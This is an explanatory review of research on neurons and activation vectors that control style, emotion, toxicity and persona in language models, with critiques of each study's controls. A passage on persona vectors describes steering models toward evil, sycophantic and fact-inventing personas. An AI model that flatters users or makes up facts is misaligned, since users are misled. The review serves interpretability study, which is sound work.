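*Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?* (April 2026) looked for neurons tied to six emotions and four rhetorical devices (metaphor, hyperbole, humour and sarcasm), mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. It kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, as Tang and colleagues did.

Their printed formula, however, leaves out the step that rescales each neuron's firing rates to add up to one. Without it, a neuron that fires on 99% of tokens in all six emotions scores 0.06, while one that fires on 60% of happy tokens and 1% of the others scores 0.54. Lower scores rank higher, so the first neuron would be chosen over the second even though it fires equally often for every emotion. With rescaling, the scores are 1.79 and 0.39, and the second neuron correctly ranks first. The researchers may have rescaled in their code.

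They then switched off the selected neurons and measured how well the model recognised each category. Accuracy rose in eight of the ten categories, by up to 10.7 points for humour, though it should have fallen if the neurons mattered. Replacing the selected neurons' activations with the average of the other neurons in the layer raised accuracy in seven categories. The researchers suggest that other neurons compensate, but the selected neurons may also not be the ones the model uses to recognise these categories.

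Their solution, called adaptive masking, first ranks neurons by how much their average activation differs between target and non-target sentences, and takes the top 10%. It then weakens each activation without removing it:

new activation = n × (1 − α × A / A_max)

Here A is the neuron's activation, A_max is its maximum and α is the strength. If accuracy on development data doesn't fall, the method changes the selection threshold and increases α. With this procedure, accuracy on the test data fell by 4.3 to 14.3 points in all ten categories, and by similar amounts on other datasets.

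This is weak evidence that the neurons cause the recognition, because the researchers adjusted the intervention until it lowered accuracy. Progressively weakening a random tenth of the neurons would presumably lower accuracy eventually too, on both new and old datasets, but they report no such control. The adaptive method also chooses neurons by a different rule, so comparing it with switching neurons off doesn't show that gentler masking caused the difference in results.

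To test steering, the researchers increased the activation of a target category's neurons while the model read sentences from other categories. They report that the model assigned the target label clearly more often for emotions and rhetorical devices. But the model only labelled sentences in this test, so the results don't show whether its own writing would sound angry or metaphorical. A model that answered "anger" every time would get a perfect score when anger was the target. The model's label might change because it now reads the sentence as angry, because the word "anger" has become a more likely answer, or because the intervention has damaged its ability to tell emotions apart.

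Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, show that even a model's choice of label can be hard to control. They asked Llama 3 8B which Big Five trait each of 60 statements from a personality questionnaire describes. For every trait, they selected the 30% of feed-forward neurons that best distinguished its statements from the others. They then set the neurons for a target trait to very high values and those for the true trait to very low ones.

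Changing neurons in a single layer made a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the trait from the model's residual stream, predict the target trait more than 80% of the time for some traits. The model's own answer was much harder to change. Changing one layer had almost no effect on it, and changing neurons throughout the model succeeded only about 50% of the time for the best trait. When these broader changes targeted "agreeableness", they often produced "extraversion" instead.

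NPTI changes free writing strongly with fewer neurons, so weak control over labels does not imply even weaker control over free writing. Recognising that a statement describes an extravert and writing like one are different tasks that may depend on different neurons. A label test can therefore miss neurons that control writing, or wrongly identify neurons that don't.

### Turning down neurons that detect toxic text

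Toxicity experiments test generated text directly. In *Whispering Experts*, Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024) weakened each neuron according to how well it detects toxic text. They ran models on 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic comments from Wikipedia discussions and recorded each neuron's highest value in every comment. They then calculated each neuron's AUROC, the chance that a random toxic comment gives a higher value than a random non-toxic one. The AUROC is 0.5 for a useless detector and 1 for a perfect one.

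Every unit with an AUROC above 0.5 has its value multiplied by

α = 1 − 2 × (AUROC − 0.5)

A unit with an AUROC of 0.55 keeps 90% of its value, one with 0.75 keeps 50%, and one with 0.9 keeps 20%. The best detectors in the tested models kept roughly 20% to 30%. The rule needs no tuning and can be built permanently into the weights. It changes many units, because about half of the irrelevant ones will score slightly above 0.5 by chance, but with this many comments such a unit typically loses only 2% or 3% of its value.

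Some of these units are not neurons in the usual sense, because Suau and colleagues also include coordinates of the feed-forward block's output. In gated models, they treat the gate and the number it multiplies as separate units. When the gate is well above zero, halving both reduces their product to about a quarter or less, so the damping can be stronger than the formula suggests.

To measure toxicity, the researchers had each model continue each of 5,000 prompts 25 times and counted the prompts for which a classifier judged at least one continuation toxic. They measured perplexity on a fixed set of Wikipedia text to check how well the altered model still predicted ordinary prose. They also tried switching off the best detectors, choosing the number separately for each model.

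| Model | Toxicity, unmodified | Toxicity, damped | Toxicity, switched off | Perplexity, unmodified | Perplexity, damped | Perplexity, switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 38.2% | 28.9% | 34.8% | 29.07 | 28.11 | 28.90 |
| Falcon 7B | 38.2% | 18.0% | 34.6% | 9.00 | 9.52 | 8.99 |
| Falcon 40B | 39.5% | 24.3% | 38.9% | 7.39 | 7.63 | 7.38 |
| MPT 7B | 33.3% | 18.7% | 29.0% | 5.98 | 6.32 | 6.04 |
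| MPT 30B | 39.2% | 24.0% | 34.1% | 5.72 | 5.98 | 5.78 |
| Llama 2 7B | 37.9% | 21.8% | 13.1% | 5.98 | 7.96 | 7.92 |
| Mistral 7B | 38.0% | 17.3% | 10.3% | 6.24 | 6.96 | 6.78 |

Damping works better than switching off in the first five models, but worse in Llama 2 and Mistral. Suau and colleagues point out that these two have gated feed-forward blocks. The Llama 3 models in the style studies have them too, so the advantage of damping may not apply to them. In Llama 2, however, switching neurons off reduced the share of correct answers to general-knowledge questions from 49.0% to 31.8%, while damping reduced it only to 46.4%.

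The researchers also compared versions of the intervention on MPT 7B. Halving the activations of a well-chosen set of detectors cut toxicity by a factor of 2.3 and raised perplexity by 0.92, while the untuned AUROC rule cut toxicity by a factor of 1.8 and raised perplexity by 0.34. Switching off every unit with an AUROC above 0.5 pushed perplexity above 1,000. Weakening random sets of units in five runs raised perplexity but hardly changed toxicity. This is good evidence that the detectors help produce toxic text, though the random-set control used a fixed damping factor instead of the AUROC rule.

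Human judges noticed a loss of coherence that perplexity mostly did not reflect. They compared continuations from damped and unmodified models for 100 prompts per model. On average, they judged the damped text less toxic in 35% of cases and more toxic in 14%, but less coherent in 32% and more coherent in 14%. For Llama 2, they judged half of the damped continuations less coherent.

Damping also halved toxicity on average when a prompt told the instruction-tuned version of Falcon 7B to be hostile. But when the prompt asked the model to speak as a combative, unethical and foolish person, toxicity fell only from 76.7% to 69.7%. Suau and colleagues suggest that the rule couldn't find the relevant neurons because the toxic comments they used don't cover the ideas of being unethical or foolish.

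### How the three approaches compare

| | NPTI | Emotion and rhetoric neurons | Toxicity damping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Raises one group and silences the opposite group | Adds a multiple of the average activation on target text | Weakens units in proportion to how well they detect toxicity |
| Units affected | About 43,000, or 9% of neurons | 1% by the entropy rule, 10% by the masking rule | All with an AUROC above 0.5, most of them slightly |
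| What the researchers judged | Free answers to questions | The label given to a sentence | Continuations of prompts |
| Judge | ChatGPT and five people | None besides the steered model, whose own label counts as the result | A classifier and human annotators |
| Random-neuron control | None reported | None reported | Five runs on one model, with fixed damping |

NPTI has the strongest measured effect on free writing, but the toxicity study has better evidence that its choice of neurons matters. Deng and colleagues could fairly easily test whether NPTI's choice matters too. Their formula scales each change in activation to the neuron's usual range, so they could apply it unchanged to 43,000 random neurons from the same layers and have the same judges score the answers.

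## Do the selected neurons cause the style?

There is good evidence that some selected neurons help cause a style, mainly for toxicity, politeness and how distant a character sounds. For other styles, either the effects are too small to be sure of, or the intervention works but nobody has shown that the choice of neurons matters.

A neuron responds to formality if its activation is higher on formal text than on informal text. Most selection rules measure only this difference. The neuron is necessary for formality if deactivating it makes the model write less formally, and sufficient if raising its activation makes the model write formally without being asked.

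A neuron can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose two neurons both promote formal greetings, and either is enough. Switching off only one changes nothing, so neither looks necessary, but switching off both removes the greeting. Or suppose a neuron promotes "thee" and "thou" but hardly fires when the model imitates Shakespeare, because the model uses other neurons to do so. Raising the neuron's activation would still produce archaic text, so it would be sufficient without being necessary.

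### Responding to a style while working against it

A neuron's input weights determine when it fires, and its output weights determine which words it promotes, so a neuron can fire mostly on text in one style but promote words from another. For example, a neuron might have an average activation of 3 on formal text and 0.2 on informal text, but add 0.5 to the score of "Hey" for each unit of activation. The model is opening a formal letter and can choose only "Greetings" or "Hey". Without this neuron, "Greetings" leads by 2 points.

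| Activation | Lead of "Greetings" over "Hey" | Probability of "Greetings" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (deactivated) | 2.0 | 88% |
| 3 (normal for formal text) | 0.5 | 62% |
| 6 (doubled) | −1.0 | 27% |

Any rule that compares activations would label this a formal neuron, yet switching it off makes the letter more formal and doubling its activation makes the letter less formal. A model might well have such neurons, which would limit formality when many other components are already increasing it. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found a similar effect in whole layers, where late feed-forward blocks tended to lower the score of the most likely next word.

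Neurons chosen by the words they promote may not cause the style, because those words reveal little about a neuron's effect on the output. For example, a neuron that promotes "True" works against the right answer if it fires mainly on false statements. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) studied how four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether a statement is true. In each model, one or two core neurons carried 53% to 57% of the preference for the right answer. The researchers also collected 81 neurons and other directions that the core neurons could influence, all of which strongly promoted or suppressed words for truth or falsehood. As the core neurons' signal grew stronger, 52 of these pushed harder towards the wrong answer, while only 16 reinforced the signal. This ratio depends on how the researchers chose the directions.

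### The Melville study

Tsogt-Ochir Enkhbayar's *Atomic Literary Styling* reports what looks like a case of this in literary prose. The paper compares the activations of GPT-2 Medium, a 355-million-parameter model, on Herman Melville's story *Bartleby, the Scrivener* and on an imitation by GPT-4. In the last eight layers, 27,122 of 32,768 neurons differed between the two texts at p < 0.05. Switching off 50 of the most discriminating neurons raised the style score from 0.793 to 0.997, though it should have lowered the score if those neurons produced Melville's style.

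The experiment is too weak to confirm Enkhbayar's suggestion that the neurons may suppress literary writing, or detect literary features so that the model can avoid them. The score combines the share of short words, sentence length and comma density, so a damaged model that strings short words together with commas could score very well. The experiment used only three prompts, the model sampled its words at random, and the paper contains no random-neuron control. The effect also changes unevenly with the number of neurons.

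| Neurons switched off in layer 21 | Change in style score |
|---|---|
| 1 | −13.4% |
| 2 | +0.05% |
| 5 | −8.0% |
| 10 | +10.8% |
| 20 | +14.0% |
| 50 | +25.7% |

With three prompts, the differences between the results for one, two and five neurons could easily be noise. In a separate test, switching off neurons in four layers at once lowered the score by 20.7%.

Enkhbayar ranked neurons by the size of the difference and ignored its direction, so the 50 may include some that were more active on GPT-4's imitation. Removing those should make the text more like Melville's, which would resolve the paradox. The opposite intervention had a similar result, which is also odd. Multiplying the activations of the top 20 Melville neurons in each layer by 2.5 shortened the average word from 5.24 to 4.62 letters and added commas, which Enkhbayar also counts as a move towards Melville. Perhaps the two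 experiments used different neurons, or perhaps these measures shift whenever something disturbs the model.

The paper's figures are also inconsistent. The text gives the largest effect size as 1.4 standard deviations, in layer 18, while a table gives 3.12, in layer 21. The neuron whose removal did the most harm was supposedly among the ten most discriminating, but it is missing from the table of the top 20. The methods section describes a significance threshold of about one in 100 million to allow for the number of neurons tested, but the count of 27,122 uses the usual 5%. A 14,000-word story should yield about 50 segments of the stated length and overlap, not 156. If the segments overlapped more than stated, they would repeat much of the same text, which would make small differences look more certain than they are.

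The unmodified model is also a poor baseline. It continues the story's opening with almost Melville's own sentence, including "an interesting and somewhat singular set of men". The model may have memorised the passage, in which case the test partly measures recall. The study usefully illustrates how neurons' response to a style can differ from their effect on generated text, but other researchers would need to repeat it before anyone could rely on the result.

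### Finding a behaviour and changing it

Research on how models store facts provides stronger evidence. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether knowing where a model stores a fact helps to change it. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, recalled correctly. To locate a fact, they added noise to the subject's name, restored the original values in a few neighbouring layers, and measured how much the probability of the right answer recovered. They then edited the weights of a single layer to make the model give a false answer.

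Knowing where restoring the original values helped most barely improved predictions of where edits would work. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the location results raised this only to 94.8%. In variations of the task, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, the location results added at most 3.2 percentage points. One proposed explanation is that many layers could store a fact, and some happen to do so.

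For style, this means a successful intervention shows where one can change the style, which may not be where the model normally produces it. *Steering at the Source* traces persona and style to three attention heads, so the main source may even lie outside the feed-forward blocks. Hase and colleagues studied facts and edited whole layers, so their result applies only indirectly to style neurons. It is still a good reason to try the same intervention on other neurons before attributing the style to the selected ones.

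In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested the claim that small groups of feed-forward neurons store facts. They applied the method behind that claim to grammar in BERT, a model that fills in missing words. The method scores each neuron by raising its activation from zero to its normal value and adding up the estimated effect on the probability of the right word. These scores are a better guide to causation than comparing activations. Using this method, they found one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those".

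Switching off the plural neuron made plural words less likely, including some that the search had not used, such as "several" and "both". BERT still chose the grammatical form nearly every time, and in the test with the largest change, accuracy fell from 100% to 94.8%. The neuron also affected "scattered", which can come before a singular noun but more often precedes a plural one. The neuron therefore seems to track which words occur together, and a formality neuron might do the same.

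Small shifts may matter more for style than for grammar, though, because formality builds up over many words, while choosing "these" over "this" is a single decision. If an intervention changed 5% of word choices from formal to informal, a 40-word reply would contain about two changes, which might be enough to alter how it reads.

Hase and colleagues conclude that a better understanding of how a model works may not show how best to change it. Niu and colleagues accept the findings about location but reject that conclusion. They blame the narrow focus on feed-forward blocks and expect an account that includes attention to give better control.

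### When the rest of the model compensates

The opposite mistake is also possible, because a neuron can matter even if switching it off changes little. When McGrath and colleagues removed one attention layer, another layer compensated, which they called the Hydra effect.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measured such compensation for single attention heads on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next word, removing it would lower the score by 0.5 if nothing else changed. If the score falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3. This self-repair occurred in several model families, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from one word to the next. Sometimes it overcorrected, so the model gave the correct word a higher score without the head.

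Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair. Before computing word scores, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Removing a component usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. Suppose a word has a score of 10, of which a head supplies 0.1, and removing the head increases the remaining contributions by 2%. The new score is 9.9 × 1.02, or about 10.1, so the word's score has risen even though the removed head had been adding to it.

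The rescaling makes likely words even more likely, so switching off a large set of neurons could exaggerate the style the model already tends to produce. This effect cannot explain the politeness result of Lai and colleagues, in which switching off the polite neurons made a mostly polite model less polite.

Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation in their own task to rescaling. They argue that the counterweights oppose the core neurons all along, rather than switching on as a backup, and that removing the core signal also removes this opposition. In Gemma 2 9B, one counterweight lowered the right answer's combined lead on true and false statements by 2.1 points in normal use, but raised it by up to 3.9 points when the researchers reversed the core signal strongly enough. The counterweight's effect changed roughly linearly between the normal and fully reversed signal.

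Their account also shows why setting a neuron to zero is a crude test. They put every intervention on a scale where +1 is the neuron's normal activation a and −1 is its activation a′ on a matched prompt of the opposite kind. Setting the neuron to v gives a position of

λ = 1 − 2(a − v) / (a − a′)

If a neuron's activation is 3 on a formal sentence and 0.2 on its informal counterpart, setting it to zero moves it only slightly past the informal value. If the activations are 4 and 3, setting it to zero moves it four times as far as the difference between the styles, into a range where the linear approximation no longer holds. Setting neurons to their average activation on the opposite style would be a fairer test.

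Deactivating formality neurons had only small effects, and self-repair could be hiding some of their contribution. But a weak result isn't always due to self-repair, because deactivating a neuron that contributes nothing also changes nothing. Enkhbayar infers that GPT-2 compensates for removed neurons because removing 50 did not do 50 times the damage of removing one. That inference assumes the neurons have similar effects, but six of the top ten did not lower the score when removed individually.

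### Small sets of neurons can still do the work

The best reply to these doubts comes from Arora and colleagues, who found that about 200 neurons almost fully account for a model's choice between singular and plural verbs. They ranked neurons by multiplying the difference in each neuron's activation between two matched prompts by the gradient of the output score with respect to that activation. The formula that Kong and colleagues print for style omits this gradient.

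They then ran two tests. Let m be the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the wrong one. A neuron is "off" when it is held at its average activation.

faithfulness = (m with only the set on − m with all off) / (m with all on − m with all off)

completeness = (m with all but the set on − m with all off) / (m with all on − m with all off)

A perfect set has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. High faithfulness shows that the set is sufficient in a strict sense, because the other neurons carry no information about the particular sentence. Low completeness shows that the set is necessary. Arora and colleagues chose the neurons using 300 pairs of sentences and got scores close to both ideal values on 40 new pairs.

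In another task, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains a given city. Changing one neuron's activation, within a range from zero to twice its normal value, could switch the most likely answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions. Individual neurons can therefore have large and understandable effects.

An exploratory post, *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, reports similar results in Google's Gemma 2 2B. Shifting the 100 neurons with the highest product of activation difference and gradient changed a word's score by 11.06 points, compared with 0.05 for random neurons. The contrast may be exaggerated, because the method shifts each neuron by its own activation difference. Highly ranked neurons tend to have large differences, so they were probably shifted much more than the random ones. The post is based on only a few kinds of prompt and about 20 hours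 of work.

These results weaken the objection that neurons are the wrong unit for explaining behaviour. But the researchers chose neurons by their estimated effect on a particular answer, not by comparing activations on two kinds of text. Applying the method to style would require a score to replace the verb's lead, such as how much more probability the model assigns to the formal version of a sentence than to the informal one. Even then, changing some of the highest-ranked neurons might make the desired output less likely.

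### What a convincing test needs

Random-neuron controls should match the selected neurons in activation size as well as in number and layer. If the selected neurons have an average activation of 5 and the random ones 0.2, setting both groups to zero changes the selected activations 25 times as much. The effect on the residual stream also depends on the lengths of the neurons' output vectors, so it is best to match the size of the total change to the residual stream. A selected set that is no better than a random one would still beat all three of three random sets a quarter of the time. With 19 random sets, the chance of beating them all falls to 5%.

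A dose curve should include small changes in both directions. In Gemma 2 2B, small increases in one neuron's activation made "Austin" slightly more likely relative to "the", while switching the neuron off or changing it greatly in either direction had the opposite effect. Testing only one large dose would have given the wrong idea of what the neuron normally does.

To test whether the selected neurons are necessary for formal style, researchers could ask for formal text and switch those neurons off. To test whether they are sufficient, researchers could give a neutral prompt and increase the same neurons' activations. Both tests should use the same neurons, because otherwise one group might turn out to be necessary and another sufficient. Researchers should also choose the neurons and how much to change their activations before seeing the new text used for testing.

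### Which style studies meet these requirements?

The table covers six studies that measured generated text.

| Study | Random-neuron control | Dose curve | Necessity | Sufficiency | Held-out text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues, style transfer | None reported | None; neurons are on or off | Good evidence for politeness, weak for formality | Not tested | Yes |
| Kong and colleagues, style transfer | None reported | For one direction of rewriting | Not tested | Some evidence, but classifiers differ from the baseline's | Unclear for the choice of dose |
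| Deng and colleagues, personality | None reported | Yes | Not tested separately | Large effect, but combined with silencing the opposite neurons | Yes |
| Suau and colleagues, toxicity | Five random sets on one model | Partial; several degrees of weakening | Good evidence | Not tested | Yes |
| Chawla and Dhiman, social distance | Three neurons, with pushes of equal size | Yes | Not tested | Good evidence for guarded replies | Yes, with nine prompts |
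| *Atomic Literary Styling*, Melville | None | Uneven | Deactivation raised the score | Changes in surface counts | Partial; main prompts come from the story |

None of the six studies meets every requirement. Only Chawla and Dhiman use a control that matches the size of the intervention, though more random neurons would make it stronger. Suau and colleagues provide the best evidence that the selected neurons are necessary.

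Only the Melville study separately tested both switching neurons off and raising their activations, and both seemed to move the text in the same direction. Chawla and Dhiman could fill this gap in a small experiment by asking the model to play a guarded character, switching off the neuron they found, and checking whether the replies become warmer.

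## How does activation steering control style, and what does it cost?

Activation steering changes a model's style by adding one vector to the residual stream, usually at every token the model generates. It doesn't involve selecting any neurons. People notice the change in emotional tone, but strong steering makes text hard to follow. The same vector can also work on one input and have the opposite effect on another.

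### From two sets of texts to one vector

A steering vector v for formality is a chosen layer's mean activation on formal text minus its mean activation on informal text. Researchers multiply v by a strength and add the result to that layer's activation as the model generates text.

Suppose the residual stream had only three coordinates, and we had one formal and one informal text about the weather, and one of each about food.

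| | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Coordinate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal, weather | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Formal, food | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Informal, weather | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Informal, food | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Formal mean | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Informal mean | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Steering vector v | 2 | −1 | 0 |

The third coordinate follows the topic, and it cancels out because both topics occur equally often in both styles. If the model is writing informally about food and its activation is (1, 2, 2), steering with a strength of 1 changes this to (3, 1, 2). The first two coordinates now match the formal average, and the topic is unchanged.

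In the example, if all the formal texts were about food and all the informal ones about the weather, the third entry of v would be 2, and the "formality" vector would push every text towards food. Steering also adds the same vector however formal the text already is, so with a strength of 1, an activation of (3, 1, 2) moves to (5, 0, 2), well past the formal average.

The choice of layer matters too. Unlike the last-layer shift that Kong and colleagues used, a shift in a middle layer passes through all the later attention heads and feed-forward blocks, so it can affect how the model builds a sentence. Some researchers steer one layer and others steer all of them, which makes steering strengths hard to compare across studies. Adding the same vector at a strength of 0.15 in every layer of a 32-layer model would shift the stream by a total of 4.8 times that vector.

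### Where style vectors began

In 2022, Subramani's group trained vectors that each made a model produce one particular sentence. Turner's group showed in 2023 that they could steer a sentence's sentiment without training, by subtracting the activations for "hate" from those for "love". Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues (2024) extended both ideas to whole styles in *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models*. Using labelled restaurant reviews, Reddit comments and Shakespearean sentences, they subtracted the average activations for the alternative styles from the average for each style.

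The researchers tested trained vectors and vectors made from recorded activations on Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model based on Meta's LLaMA. Training the vectors took about 150 hours each for the reviews and for Shakespeare, while recording activations took at most eight hours per dataset. The activation-based vectors also steered the model more strongly. A classifier could distinguish positive from negative reviews very well using activations from almost any layer after the second, but the researchers steered only layers 18 to 20, which had worked best in a small trial.

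In Konen and colleagues' examples, steering changed more than style. When they steered towards positive sentiment and asked about family life in 1980, the model described "great food" and a delicious breakfast, because the vector came from restaurant reviews. Steering towards sadness at a strength of 1 produced a description of an elderly woman "with a sadly sadly sadly". With the Shakespeare vector, the model defined happiness in archaic English but also changed the content, adding that the soul "duly commends itself to the Lord". For Shakespearean style, they give only examples like this one, so their measured results concern sentiment and emotion.

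### What human readers noticed

In January 2026, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues from the same institute published *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, which they describe as the first human evaluation of activation steering. They steered a version of Llama 3 8B towards anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise. They chose a version without the usual safety restrictions because it had responded best to style vectors in early trials. They applied the vectors in every layer, at eight strengths from 0 to 0.35.

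The 190 participants were native speakers of English who had passed a short test on recognising emotions in text. Each read the model's answers to one of 19 prompts, such as "Write a letter to your parents", and rated every answer from 0 to 7 for each of the six emotions and for comprehensibility. Ten people rated the answers to each prompt. The table gives their average ratings for the intended emotion.

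| Target emotion | Strength 0 | Strength 0.15 | Strength 0.25 | Strength 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.91 | 1.63 | 2.95 | 3.10 |
| Disgust | 0.75 | 1.98 | 4.54 | 4.86 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 2.17 | 4.03 | 4.80 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.81 | 4.28 | 3.83 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 2.30 | 3.23 | 3.54 |

The surprise vector did not raise the surprise rating, which fell slightly from 1.47 to 1.18. For the other five emotions, the direction of the vector clearly matters. At the highest strength, the fear vector raised the fear rating to 4.80, while the disgust vector left it at 0.92. Each emotion's vector thus serves as a control for the others, although the vectors may differ in length.

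Diallo and colleagues recommend a strength of about 0.15, since comprehensibility starts to fall at slightly higher strengths. For disgust, the comprehensibility rating was 5.83 without steering, 5.70 at 0.15, 4.66 at 0.25 and 2.77 at 0.35. The rating fell less for fear, from 5.79 without steering to 5.69, 5.22 and 4.11 at the same strengths. But for anger, disgust and fear, the recommended strength increases the emotion only about a third as much as the highest strength does. A user who wants a clearly fearful text might reasonably prefer 0.25, where the fear rating is nearly twice as high as at 0.15 and the text is only slightly harder to understand.

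Steering towards anger at full strength also raised disgust from 0.70 to 2.68, almost as large an increase as for anger itself. Steering also changed the content. Without it, the model describes a typical 1980s family that eats spaghetti and watches television together. With the anger vector at 0.20, the children wear the same clothes every day because their parents can't afford new ones. The researchers compare style to a filter that leaves the facts alone, but in this example steering made the text angrier by changing the family's circumstances.

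For each emotion, the researchers also correlated the average human rating at each strength with the score from an automatic emotion classifier. The correlations were 0.97 or higher for disgust, fear and sadness, 0.81 for joy, 0.76 for anger and 0.16 for surprise, with an average of 0.776. This average measures agreement on emotional intensity, although the abstract presents it as agreement on text quality. Each correlation uses only eight points, and any two curves that rise together will correlate strongly. With the anger vector, the classifier's anger score rose only from about 0.05 to 0.2, while its disgust score passed 0.5. Someone relying on the classifier alone might have concluded that the vector mainly produces disgust.

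Individual readers often disagreed. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, agreement for single raters was between 0.24 and 0.43 for the five emotions that responded, while agreement for averages over ten raters was between 0.71 and 0.87. The study therefore supports claims about readers' average impression of a text, but not about any one reader's impression.

### Persona vectors and the collapse of coherency

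Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, apply the same subtraction to character traits. The method uses written instructions instead of collected texts. Five instructions ask the model to show a trait, such as sycophancy, and five ask it not to. The model answers the same 20 questions under every instruction, giving 200 answers. The vector is the average activation over the answers that show the trait minus the average over those that don't. Using the same questions on both sides avoids the kind of topic bias that mixed restaurant food into Konen's vectors.

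*Steering at the Source* (Izawa et al., ICML 2026) examines what happens when such vectors are strong. It covers six personas: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating (making up facts), humorous, passionate, and a "loser" who expects to fail and gives up easily. The researchers steered the residual stream in one layer of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4.1-mini rated the answers from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherency, meaning how clear and relevant to the question they were.

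Coherency fell much faster when the researchers amplified a trait than when they suppressed it. The next table gives scores for single answers by Qwen when the prompt already asked for the persona and the researchers also added the vector. In the humorous persona, Qwen explains how to recycle household items, and in the loser persona, it advises someone who has missed a deadline.

| Strength | Humorous: trait | Humorous: coherency | Loser: trait | Loser: coherency |
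|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.9 | 78.3 | 53.8 | 89.5 |
| 1.0 | 91.2 | 45.6 | 89.1 | 70.8 |
| 1.5 | 86.9 | 10.7 | 90.1 | 58.8 |
| 2.0 | 68.8 | 2.2 | 94.9 | 52.8 |
| 2.5 | 55.9 | 0.3 | 95.8 | 37.1 |

The prompt alone made the model very humorous, so steering added almost no humor before it ruined the answer. At a strength of 2.5, most of the text is the word "like". Steering had more room to strengthen the loser persona, where a strength of 1 raised the trait by 35 points and lowered coherency by 19 points.

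Scores on standard benchmarks largely failed to reflect the damage. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, scores fell by no more than 0.5% for every persona except hallucination, even at steering strengths that made free-form answers incoherent. This is probably because the model only has to pick an option on MMLU, while in a long answer each odd word becomes part of the input for the next. Scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, fell only at strengths where coherency had already collapsed.

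Perplexity was also an unreliable guide to coherency. In Llama it roughly followed the collapse, but in Qwen it rose by similar amounts whether the researchers amplified or suppressed a trait, although amplifying did far more harm to coherency. Repetition may be part of the reason, because a long run of "like, like, like" is nonsense but easy to predict. Lai and Kong used perplexity to measure fluency in their studies of style neurons, so they could have missed similar damage.

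The coherency score has its own weaknesses. The judge's instructions reserve 100 for answers with no hallucinations, so successfully steering a model toward the hallucinating persona may lower its score. Three people agreed with the judge in about 92% of comparisons, but each comparison paired an answer scoring above 80 with one scoring between 10 and 30. The comparisons therefore show that the judge can detect a collapse in coherency, but they don't test whether it can measure a small decline.

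### Steering three attention heads

The researchers suspected that the residual stream was the wrong place to steer, because it collects the output of every earlier component and so contains much that is unrelated to the persona. So they looked for where the persona enters the stream. The direction of the persona vector changed gradually from layer to layer until one attention layer (layer 20 in Qwen and layer 14 in Llama), where it changed sharply and then stayed almost constant.

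To find the heads responsible, they split that layer's persona vector into the contributions of its heads. If cᵢ is the contribution of head i and c is the sum of all the contributions, the head's score is

sᵢ = cᵢ · c

For example, three heads that contribute (3, 0), (1, 1) and (−1, 0) add up to c = (3, 1), and their scores are 9, 4 and −3. The scores always add up to the squared length of c, here 10, so each score is the head's share of the layer's persona signal. A negative score means the head's contribution opposes the combined contribution of the other heads.

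In each model, three heads scored much higher than the others, and in Llama they were the same three for every persona. In Qwen, the researchers used the same three heads to steer five personas, but used three heads in the previous layer to steer hallucination. They call these heads Style Modulation Heads.

A high score only means that a head's output differs between personas, and most selection rules for style neurons rely on the same kind of evidence. But Izawa and colleagues also ran the causal tests that most neuron studies lack. Adding the persona vector to individual heads strengthened the trait under neutral instructions. When the instructions asked for the trait, setting high-scoring heads to zero sharply lowered the trait score, but removing random heads did not. Coherency and MMLU scores stayed stable. However, the researchers removed high-scoring heads in three layers, so the test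 doesn't show that three heads alone are responsible for a persona.

The researchers then compared five steering methods. They tested each method at many strengths and recorded the highest trait score it reached while coherency stayed above a given threshold, then averaged these scores over thresholds from 80 upwards. These are three of the results for amplifying a trait under neutral instructions.

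| Where the researchers added the vector | Humorous, Qwen | Loser, Llama | Hallucination, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after the feed-forward block | 17.8 | 40.4 | 26.4 |
| Residual stream after attention | 29.6 | 45.6 | 56.3 |
| Output of the whole attention layer | 28.9 | 50.6 | 36.3 |
| Three heads | 60.7 | 53.8 | 38.5 |
| Three heads and the heads that oppose them | 41.1 | 43.3 | 25.9 |

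Across both models, steering three heads did best in 20 of the 24 amplification and suppression comparisons. Hallucination in Llama was one of the exceptions. Three-head steering beat the next-best method by about 3 points for Llama's loser persona and by about 20 points for Qwen's humorous one. When the researchers amplified the harmful personas, steering the residual stream sometimes lowered MMLU and IFEval scores less than steering the heads did.

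The five rows differ less than they appear to. The model adds the attention layer's output directly to the residual stream, so the second and third rows change the stream at the same point and differ only in the vector. Steering the three heads also adds a fixed vector there, because a head's output is only multiplied by a matrix before it enters the stream. We could therefore get the same result by steering the residual stream with the right vector. The experiment shows that a vector built from three heads preserves coherency better than one taken from the whole stream. This fits the researchers' idea that the usual vector contains noise, but the improvement comes from removing that noise rather than from steering somewhere other than the stream.

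The researchers also found such heads in Google's Gemma 3 12B and in a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, but in those models the heads were spread across several layers.

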